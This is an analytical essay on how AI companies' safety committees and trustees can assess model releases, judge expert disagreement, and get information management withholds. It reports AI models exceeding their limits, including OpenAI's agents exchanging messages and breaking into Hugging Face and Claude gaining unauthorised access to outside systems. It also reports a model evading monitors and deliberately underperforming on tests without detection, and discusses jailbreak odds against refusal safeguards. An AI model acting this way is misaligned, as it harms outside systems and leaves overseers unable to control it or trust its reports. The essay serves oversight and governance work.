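### Where specialists are needed

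Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has Critical cybersecurity ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. An economist can't tell whether a particular system counts as well protected, but anyone who reads the definition can see that a model needs to meet only one of the conditions.

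OpenAI's safeguards must stop malicious users and also prevent the model from taking harmful actions that nobody requested, which can happen before the model has any customers. Specialists have to attack the safeguards to find out how well they work. Under the framework, staff also choose how to measure each safeguard and what score it needs, and a generalist can check that they did so in advance.

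Estimating the likelihood of harm takes several kinds of knowledge. For cyberattacks, a rough formula is:

expected successful attacks = serious attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the attack then works

AI researchers can help with the last two terms. The number of attempts depends on criminals and hostile governments, and police and intelligence officers probably understand those groups better than AI researchers do.

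Managers can estimate the revenue they would lose in a delay, but the effect on the public depends on what people do with the extra time. A generalist can ask who will use it and for what. If software companies use a three-month delay to repair their products, it could prevent a lot of harm. The benefit ends once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. In 2025, the AI Security Institute, a research body in the UK government, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the best models. It later found a narrower gap, but warned that this didn't show whether open models would match the most recent advances.

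Who may impose the remaining risk on others is mainly a moral and political question. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a designee is responsible for "accepting any residual risks", although most of the people who could be harmed don't work at OpenAI. A specialist might be able to show that a release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, but that knowledge doesn't give the specialist a right to accept the risk for everyone. An unelected committee has only a slightly better claim to that right, which is a good reason for it to publish its reasoning.

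The judgement is harder when a competitor has already released a dangerous model with weaker protections. In that case, OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the competitor. Judging the effect on overall risk takes specialists, but a generalist can easily check whether OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change.

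### The UK's hardest hacking test

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how much a committee can make of a technical result. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had planted weak points for models to find in earlier networks, but Zero Energy has no planted ones.

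Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

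The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A committee deciding whether to release GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on could have drawn these conclusions:

| Condition or result | What the committee could infer | What it could not infer |
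|---|---|---|
| 12 successes in 12 runs | The model can break into this network reliably | How often it would succeed elsewhere |
| Median cost of $168 | The price of using the model would not deter a serious attacker | The full cost of a real attack |
| No active defenders | Good defences may fail if nobody is watching them | Whether a security team would notice in time |
| Safeguards off | OpenAI can't argue that the model lacks the ability | How often the safeguards would stop an attacker |

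If the model's true success rate on Zero Energy were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the institute repeated the test on one network, so the 12 runs provide much less information about other companies' networks than runs on 12 different networks would.

It would be a mistake for a committee to combine this result with GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's tests and conclude that 8.5% of attacks would work. Although 8.5% of forbidden requests got through and the unrestricted model always succeeded, that conclusion wouldn't follow even if GPT-6.2 Astra had exactly the same refusal rate.

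Suppose an attacker needs only one forbidden answer and can ask ten times. If every attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

If the attacker instead needs three forbidden answers and has one attempt at each, the chance of getting all three is 0.085³, or about 1 in 1,600. Both results are compatible with the same refusal rate, and neither calculation includes OpenAI's other protections, such as monitoring users and banning accounts. To find out what the safeguards add, the committee would need a test in which skilled people try to get past the complete system. Specialists would have to run that test, but a generalist could see that it was missing and ask for it.

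The institute was right to switch the safeguards off, because it wanted to measure the model's ability. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged. A committee member could learn that from the summary, and could also ask how many of GPT-6 Astra's runs didn't finish and why.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

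Another evaluator's results look less alarming. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. These results don't contradict the UK institute's, because breaking into a simulated company network and finding new flaws in real products are different tasks. A committee should check whether experts are addressing the same question before choosing between them.

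People with technical knowledge sometimes disagree about deployment. The three fired researchers who wrote to OpenAI's safety committee treated the growing difficulty of monitoring models as a reason to hold back some developments, while OpenAI stressed that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. A generalist can't settle this disagreement by inspecting the model.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts without being able to judge their technical claims directly, and identified five kinds of evidence:

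- the arguments the experts make and how they answer each other
- whether other experts agree
- what people who can assess expertise think of them
- their interests and biases
- their past record

A novice may not understand an argument's technical premises but can often notice when one expert answers an objection and the other avoids it. OpenAI's committee could ask the company to reply to each of the researchers' points in writing, then let the researchers respond. Goldman warned that a polished speaker can appear to know more than they do, which is a good reason to prefer written replies over a presentation.

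The number of experts on each side matters only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose a committee thinks it equally likely that a safeguard is adequate or inadequate, and consults an expert who is right 80% of the time. If the expert approves, the committee should be 80% confident in the safeguard. A second, independent expert who also approves raises that to 94%:

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%

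If the second expert just follows the first, the committee should stay at 80%. So ten employees who all relied on the same Safeguards Report may add little to the opinion of the person who wrote it.

In established fields such as medicine, degrees, professional licences and the opinions of other specialists are useful signs of expertise. Frontier AI has no equivalent of a medical licence, and some of its best researchers have unusual careers, but a committee can still ask outside specialists to assess the people who designed a test. The National Cyber Security Centre's review of Zero Energy was this kind of check, and it gives a novice more reason to trust the network's design.

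Both sides of the monitoring dispute may be biased. OpenAI's employees may own shares, and the researchers may resent losing their jobs. Neither possibility shows who is right. People across the AI industry may also share a bias, which would make their agreement less reassuring. An evaluator who gains nothing from the release can help only if they have seen the same evidence.

Goldman's last kind of evidence, past record, is powerful because a novice can often check a prediction once the result is known. People who know no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happened on the predicted day. Almost nobody has a useful record of predicting AI disasters because they are too rare, but experts can make predictions about smaller events. Constantin quotes the UK institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, admitting that he and his colleagues had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". OpenAI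 also wrongly expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level.

A committee could build a better record by asking each expert for a probability before every launch, such as the chance that someone will get past the safeguards within 30 days. It could then score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If someone did get past the safeguards, an expert who had put the chance at 10% would score 0.81, and one who had said 60% would score 0.16. One forecast proves little, but after 30 or 40 the committee would have a much better idea of whom to trust.

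### How many specialists does a body need?

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, treats membership as one of five design choices, along with the board's responsibilities, legal structure, decision-making and resources. It compares options for each instead of recommending a single design. The right number of specialists therefore depends on the board's other features. A body that only elects directors needs fewer than one that approves each release.

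A body that approves releases should probably have at least two members who can read the technical evidence themselves, as OpenAI's committee now does. If only one member can, the others can't tell when that person is wrong, and a vote of five people may reflect only that person's opinion. Two specialists can challenge each other, and the generalists can use Goldman's methods to judge their disagreement.

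Adding more people from the same field soon stops helping. Suppose each specialist has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a safety report. If they work independently, two have a 75% chance of catching it, and five have a 97% chance. But if 20% of flaws are invisible to everyone with their training, no number of them can catch more than 80%. Someone from a different field might catch some of the rest.

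No committee can have a specialist from every field. Building a single cybersecurity test took the UK institute, a private firm and a government agency. A committee could sensibly have two permanent specialists, one in machine learning and one in testing the safety or security of complex systems, and call on others for particular dangers. OpenAI's framework similarly lets its internal Safety Advisory Group get independent opinions, including from people who aren't AI experts.

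The permanent specialists also need to know when to consult an outside expert. A machine learning professor may be too confident about biology, so the committee could decide in advance which test results require one.

### Making the company prove its case

How much expertise a body needs also depends on who has the burden of proof. If outsiders must show that a model is dangerous, they have to win an argument against the people who built it. If the company must show that the model is safe enough, a generalist can refuse approval because an important claim lacks evidence. When the evidence is inconclusive, the model is released under the first rule and held back under the second.

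Capability thresholds can shift the burden of proof to the company. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies include commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before suitable protections are in place. OpenAI applied part of this idea to Astra on 7 August by tightening security without waiting for proof that the model was Critical.

A safety case helps a generalist see whether the company has met its burden of proof. It starts with a general claim, such as "malicious users can't cause severe harm with this model". The company divides this into smaller claims and presents evidence for them. A reader can then look for a claim without evidence, or a test that doesn't measure what the claim is about.

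OpenAI's framework contains the parts of such an argument. For High models, OpenAI has to make at least one claim about its safeguards for every plausible known route to severe harm. The table compares some of the suggested evidence with what OpenAI announced about Astra in September.

| Claim | Evidence the framework suggests | What OpenAI announced | What a generalist could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
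| Malicious users can't get dangerous help | Attacks by experts and automated systems | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with tricks | What score did you require beforehand? |
| Monitoring stops misuse in time | How much misuse the monitors catch, and how fast staff respond | Extra monitoring and a round-the-clock response programme | What share do they catch, and how quickly? |
| The model stays within its instructions | Extensive testing in realistic settings | Astra made no attempt on the bait in tests where its predecessor did so 56% of the time | Would it behave the same way if it didn't suspect a test? |
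| Monitors catch a model that disobeys | Trials with a model or person trying to evade them | Astra sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tests | Which other safeguard makes up for this? |

A person can ask these questions without understanding how a language model works. Specialists still have to judge the answers, but an evasive or missing answer is also informative. OpenAI may have answered some of these questions in the longer technical document it published with the model. A committee could ask staff to fill in such a table with exact references.

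A generalist can also compare a company's findings with its own rules. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model might deliberately underperform in tests, the company should either find a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. In tests designed to push Astra to underperform, OpenAI found that it could do so deliberately without monitors detecting it. This matters less for cybersecurity, where Astra already has the highest rating, than for biology and AI research. A committee member could ask which of the two precautions OpenAI took in those areas.

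Sometimes the missing evidence is even more basic. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations" in the Hugging Face incident. The monitors' quality therefore made no difference. Anyone reviewing a claim that monitoring would contain a rogue model could have asked for a list of where the monitors were running.

But a safety case can look complete and still be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that its safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The contractor had also left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified".

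A generalist could have counted the open hazards and refused to accept the document. Finding a danger the engineers had overlooked would have been much harder. The same is probably true of AI: a committee can check whether a company has dealt with every danger on its list, but it needs independent specialists to look for others.

A burden of proof can also be too heavy. No one can prove that a powerful model will never cause severe harm, so a committee that demanded certainty would reject every release, including those that help defenders more than attackers. The company and the committee need to agree on a standard that a good model could meet.

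### The missing standard for Critical models

OpenAI's framework contains several pages of possible safeguards and tests for High models. When Astra reached the Critical level, the framework had no equivalent for Critical models, only OpenAI's promise to halt development until the company had specified the necessary protections.

OpenAI could argue that it specified the protections on 7 August, when it listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption and additional monitoring. The framework doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to publish them there before work continues.

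This reading is possible but not very convincing. The list names types of protection but sets no passing scores, so "additional monitoring" could mean a system that catches 99% of dangerous actions or one that catches half. OpenAI also wrote the list within a day of deciding it couldn't rule out the Critical rating. In September, it concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but a generalist had no published Critical standard to check that conclusion against.

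Deciding what standard a Critical model should have to meet takes more expertise than comparing a result with a required score. But noticing that the standard was missing took no technical knowledge, because the document included a promise to write it.

It is also unclear who could make OpenAI keep its promise to halt. According to Not For Private Gain, Californian law lets the state penalise OpenAI for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, but that framework omits the commitment to stop developing Critical models. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. If the state can't enforce the older promise, the safety committee may be best placed to do so.

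### What OpenAI changed in November

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI announced some rules that are much easier to check. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says that OpenAI now trains the models it is developing without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, they stop the job automatically. When staff order a research job to stop, the model's output must end within 35 seconds.

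A generalist can test a 35-second limit by asking for the times from recent drills. They might also notice that the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If the August limits of 30 minutes for an alert and 30 more to rule out a false alarm still apply, a model could act for about an hour before then, unless the system stops it automatically. Specialists would have to estimate how much damage it could do in that time.

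The November rules are more useful for containing a model than for deciding whether OpenAI should release it. That decision requires stronger safety cases, which the company admits are a long way off. In September, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each more capable generation of models behaves in new and complex ways. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misbehaviour. A committee could use them to find missing evidence, but shouldn't treat a complete set of documents as proof of safety.

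OpenAI has also proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models exceed agreed limits on ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has left open the exact threshold and how to pass it. In the meantime, the safety committee could set its own threshold, such as a minimum share of staged sabotage attempts that monitors must catch before a launch. Specialists would need to design the trials and explain what the monitors can realistically achieve. The generalists could then help decide how many missed attempts are acceptable.

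## How can the body learn what management does not tell it?

A generalist can point out that evidence is missing only if they know it should exist, and at an AI company most people with that knowledge work for management. Research on ordinary company boards suggests that independent members who lack information can harm a company instead of helping it.

### When outside directors help and when they hurt

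Outside directors don't work for the company, so they should find it easier than insiders to challenge the chief executive, but they also know less about the business. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, found that adding outsiders improved a company's performance when information about it was easy to get, and worsened performance when information was hard to get.

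Simply comparing companies can't establish this, because a struggling company may appoint outsiders in response to its troubles. Duchin and colleagues therefore used changes in the rules. Between 1999 and 2003, Congress and the American stock exchanges began to require listed companies to fill every audit committee seat and a majority of board seats with independent directors. Some companies already complied in 2000, while others had to appoint more outsiders. The study compared how the two groups' performance changed by 2005.

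To measure the cost of information, Duchin and colleagues looked at the analysts who forecast each company's profits. They treated information as cheap if many analysts followed the company, their forecasts were close together, and the forecasts proved accurate. They combined these measures into an index, *C*, which runs from 0 for the cheapest information to 1 for the most expensive. In simplified form, they estimated:

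effect of adding outsiders = β + γ × *C*

Here β is the effect at the companies that are easiest to understand, and γ is how much the effect changes from one end of the index to the other. In an earlier draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) explained why γ should be negative. Insiders may run a company partly for their own benefit, and outsiders can correct that, but outsiders make worse decisions as their information gets worse. When information is hard enough to get, the harm from those decisions outweighs the benefit of correcting insiders.

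The estimates fit this theory. The table shows the effect of raising the share of independent directors by 10%, or about one more outsider on a board of ten, as summarised in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011).

| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies with the cheapest information | Quarter with the most expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +1.3% | −1.7% |
| Market value relative to the cost of replacing the company's assets | +8.1% | −15.8% |
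| Annual stock return | +3.8% | −2.4% |

Across all the companies, extra outsiders made no clear difference. The gains and losses probably cancelled out, which may explain why many earlier studies found no benefit from independent boards.

The directors' expertise had no significant effect on performance either. But Duchin and colleagues measured expertise by things like financial training, university posts and jobs at other companies, not by knowledge of the company's own technology. The result therefore doesn't show that machine learning researchers add nothing to OpenAI's safety committee.

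Tung notes that directors can see much more than analysts, so the index is only a rough guide to what a board knows. Managers can also make their company easier or harder to forecast by choosing how much to tell analysts. The study measured profits and share prices, not safety. Still, almost all the important facts about an unreleased AI model are in internal records, so they are very hard for outsiders to get. Adding independent members to a guardian body without giving them better access could make its decisions worse.

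### Ten tests and five results

A company can mislead a guardian body without giving it a single false result. Suppose staff run ten independent tests on a new model. Each test has a 30% chance of flagging a dangerous model and a 5% chance of flagging a safe one. Before seeing any results, the body thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. If it sees all ten results and they are all clean, the chance falls to:

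(0.2 × 0.7¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 1%

Now suppose management always picks five clean results from the ten and shows the body only those. It can do this unless more than five tests raised a flag, which would happen with about 5% of dangerous models and almost no safe ones. The body would therefore see much the same thing in either case, and the chance of danger is:

(0.2 × 0.953) / (0.2 × 0.953 + 0.8 × 1.000) ≈ 19%

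The members have learned almost nothing. If they didn't know about the other five tests, they would wrongly put the chance at about 5%.

| What the body sees | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No results | 20% |
| Five clean results that management picked from the ten | 19% |
| Five clean results that the body picked at random from the ten | 5% |
| Ten clean results | 1% |
| Ten results, of which three are flags | 86% |

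A dangerous model would raise three flags on average. Management could leave out all three and still have seven clean results to choose from.

The body therefore benefits a great deal from choosing the results itself, even if it has time to look at only half. A complete list of the tests would also help. If members know that staff ran ten tests, and that management would have shown them all ten if all were clean, then being shown only five clean results would raise the chance of danger to about 37%.

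Real tests often share methods and blind spots, so they aren't fully independent and the exact figures wouldn't apply. But selection would still be a problem, even if it weren't deliberate. Someone has to reduce thousands of pages to a short briefing, and a manager who believes the model is safe may leave out a worrying result because it looks like a mistake.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident

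Management can also fail to report a danger it hasn't recognised. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems after employees had seen several warning signs. Not For Private Gain has assembled the dates from company disclosures and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or decided |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance |
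| 27 June | OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then repaired |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, which it had also reported to the police |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

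OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face's announcement. What its safety committee knew at each stage is not public. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to explain how it kept the committee informed and what the committee did in response. An OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so the committee may have had, or should have had, earlier warnings.

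A briefing in May probably wouldn't have helped, because the people who had seen the messages didn't know they mattered. But by 27 June, staff had recognised the activity as suspicious and decided that the evaluation could continue. If OpenAI had required staff to report every such decision to it, the committee could have questioned this one at least ten days before the attack. The restart on 7 July was another obvious opportunity for OpenAI to consult the committee. The committee might have agreed with the staff both times, but it would have known about the decisions.

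Anthropic's managers also did not know everything their own models had done. On 30 July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR.

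If the trustees had asked in early August how many incidents there had been, managers would have said three and believed it. The managers learned the right number partly because an outsider was about to receive the underlying records. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, but someone outside the company should check the search, because it used an AI model to look for misbehaviour by models like itself.

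### Who controls each channel

A guardian body has several possible ways to get information, and management has much more control over some than others.

| Channel | Who decides what the body learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Management | Managers choose what to include |
| Raw test results | The body, if it has a right to any file it wants; otherwise management | Members may not know which files matter |
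| Direct contact with staff | The employees, unless managers choose who attends or sit in | Employees depend on managers for their jobs |
| Whistleblowing | An individual employee | The account may be late, partial or wrong |
| External evaluators | The evaluator, within the access the company allows | The company may be able to limit or end that access |
| Audits | The auditor, within limits set by a contract or law | The rules the auditor checks may be weak |

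Briefings are necessary because someone has to explain the evidence, but a body that depends on them may not know when a decision is coming, as OpenAI's board found when ChatGPT launched. Raw results and contact with staff work best together, because an engineer can tell a member which of 500 files to open, and the member can check the engineer's claim against the file.

If managers send the head of a team, the body will probably hear the team's agreed position. The body could instead pick a few people from the list of those who worked on the tests, speak to them without managers present, and ask each of them which result they would most want the body to see.

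Of the channels in the table, only whistleblowing can bring the body something neither it nor management thought to look for. But employees may wait until they have little left to lose. The three safety researchers who warned OpenAI's committee in October about monitoring had already been fired. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires whistleblower protections, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but legal protection may not reassure someone who expects to lose a promotion or the trust of colleagues. A reporting line straight to the body's chair, without passing through the company's lawyers, would at least keep managers from learning about a complaint before the body does.

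The body also needs a way to check what whistleblowers say. Ilya Sutskever's 2023 memo to OpenAI's directors included claims he had heard second-hand and never verified. Members with access to the underlying records could check such claims discreetly before deciding whether to confront management.

Companies have to send regulators some information that a guardian body could also use. SB 53 requires reports of serious safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require them within 72 hours. An AI company could copy the body on every report. These reports wouldn't cover near misses, which are often more useful as warnings, so the body would need a lower threshold for the reports it receives.

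### What METR found at Anthropic

External evaluators can combine technical skill with access to private records. The nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times. In the first review, a 2025 pilot, METR obtained evidence that Anthropic had not published, and both Anthropic's report and METR's assessment changed before publication (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

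The next review shows why a guardian body should read more than an evaluator's verdict. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It based this on eight claims, some about the models, such as that they probably weren't very good at acting covertly, and others about how well Anthropic's protections would limit any harm.

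Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

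A manager could accurately tell the trustees that an outside evaluator agreed the risk was low, yet leave out the reasons, which determine how long that conclusion will hold. Good safeguards might also contain the next model, but a model's limited ability stops being a protection once Anthropic trains a more capable one. A trustee who knew only the conclusion might relax when METR's reasoning implied more caution.

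METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This resembles the ten-test example, although Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples from the public and did give them to METR. The company could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. However, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had no way to find out what that version left out. They described their review as "relatively lightweight".

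METR has since gained much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can still make them redact certain sensitive findings.

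METR published two assessments on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A guardian body would want to know about that disagreement, because an early warning is meant to prompt preparations before the risk becomes high.

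The public can't fully check the second assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A guardian body might therefore face a difficult judgement even if Anthropic gave it the unredacted version, but its members could at least examine the evidence themselves.

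### Is the evaluator independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

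Some evidence suggests that such ties matter. Tung describes a study by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim of 100 of the largest American companies between 1996 and 2005. They looked at directors who counted as independent but shared a background with the chief executive, such as military service, a home region or an industry. When at least one member of an otherwise independent audit committee had such a tie, the chief executive's bonus was about $734,000 higher (the average bonus was $2.6 million). The study didn't account for every other kind of social influence on boards, but it suggests that people can be lenient towards someone like themselves without being paid for it.

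METR hasn't obviously been lenient, since it criticised Anthropic's reasoning or conclusions in May, October and November. METR's lack of authority is a bigger problem. When Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But those supervisors act for a government, while Anthropic invited METR and could presumably ask it to leave.

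A guardian body could fix much of this by hiring the evaluator directly. The contract could require management to give the evaluator access, allow only the body to end the arrangement, and require the evaluator to send the body its full findings before managers can ask for redactions. Managers could still be slow to hand over files, but the evaluator could complain to the body instead of to those managers.

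The body should also ask for the evidence behind the evaluator's conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which included an appendix on its methods but not the instructions it gave to AI tools. She accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. A guardian body can see more of the evidence in private, and could pay a second evaluator to repeat an important test.

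### What audits can add

An evaluator investigates how dangerous a model is, while an auditor usually checks whether a company has followed its rules. Anthropic says the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month after that deadline, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check.

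Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that makes it the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Managers can't cancel a legally required audit, but these audits don't start until 2028, and an annual audit can easily miss a release as fast as Astra's.

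Cotra doubts that the industry is ready for audits of risk. AI companies' safety claims are often too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no agreed way to test whether a model might try to escape human control. When Astra reached the Critical level, for example, an auditor would have had no written standard to check it against. Cotra would rather have investigators first produce new evidence about the risks and then develop standards from it.

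Audits can still show a guardian body whether its information is complete. An auditor could compare the tests in management's briefing with the computer records of every test staff ran, and look for incidents the body was never told about. This takes much less judgement than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. At listed American companies, independent directors already oversee the audit of the accounts, so having a safety auditor report to the guardian body would be a fairly small step.

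### Secrecy, security and delay

Anthropic says that some safety evidence could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons not to publish the evidence, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from a company's own guardian body, whose members can sign confidentiality agreements.

Members can move between companies, as Paul Christiano did. Even if he kept every promise of confidentiality, he could find it hard to forget how a competitor trains its models. A company could reasonably withhold technical details that would help a rival and have little bearing on risk. But if managers alone decide which details qualify, they can use the exception to hide bad news.

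METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests a solution. The company could give the body a list of everything it has withheld, with a reason for each item. An evaluator who had seen the complete evidence would tell the body whether any of the withheld items could change its decision. Members would then know whether they needed to insist on seeing more, without being told what the items contained.

Security is a more serious concern, because each extra copy of a dangerous result could be stolen. Members can read sensitive files on company equipment in company offices, as METR's staff do. They also rarely need the most dangerous details. To judge a biological risk, for example, a member needs to know how often the model gave correct help and how the testers checked it, but not the instructions the model gave. If a decision depends on those instructions, a specialist with the right security clearance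 can read them and report back.

Better access can also slow a release, as information requests by OpenAI's committee have done. A body causes the longest delays when it starts asking questions at the end, so it should receive results as staff complete each test. It could also agree with management on which records it must have before a launch. If any were missing, the release would wait, which would give managers a good reason to deliver them on time.

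The body can find common problems by reading a random sample of transcripts. If 1 in 100 transcripts contained a particular problem, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one example. If only 1 in 1,000 did, the chance would fall to 26%, and a sample that size would almost certainly miss something as rare as the four incidents Anthropic found. To find rare dangers, the body needs a targeted search of all the records, preferably run by someone who doesn't report to the managers who want to release the model.

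## How much staff, time and money does the body need?

Searching a company's records and questioning its employees takes far more time than part-time members usually have. OpenAI's restructuring agreements require the company to give the Foundation, at no charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone was employed to help the Foundation oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, mainly to run its grant programmes, and still had no chief executive.

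The safety committee may have help that outsiders don't know about, because the contract covering this support is unpublished. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to state in its first annual mission report how much money, staff and access to OpenAI's technology the committee gets. The report was due about a year after the restructuring closed in late October 2025, but it did not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

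Most of the committee's members also have demanding jobs elsewhere, and their remit is wide. The chair, Zico Kolter, has said it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and Fortune (2025) gave the example of a chatbot whose poor design harms people's mental health.

Anthropic's trustees reportedly meet every week and see the company's leaders as often as every other week. If each weekly meeting lasts one or two hours, that comes to about 50 to 100 hours a year, not counting reading time. Public accounts of the trust include no figures for its staff or budget.

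### A year's work in hours

The estimate below is for a five-member body that reviews every major model, and most of its inputs are guesses. It assumes that the company releases six major models a year and produces 3,000 pages of evidence on each. The staff divide all the pages among themselves, and each member reads a 400-page selection. Everyone reads 20 pages an hour, which is slow because much of the material is technical.

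Staff also send the company 25 questions about each release and spend two hours on each question, including checking the answer. Twenty-five questions is realistic for a careful reviewer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on answers to more than two dozen questions about a single Anthropic Risk Report. Each member spends another ten hours discussing the release and deciding what to do.

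Reviewing a model before employees use it takes half as long as reviewing a release. The regular work includes attending meetings, interviewing employees and reading samples of transcripts.

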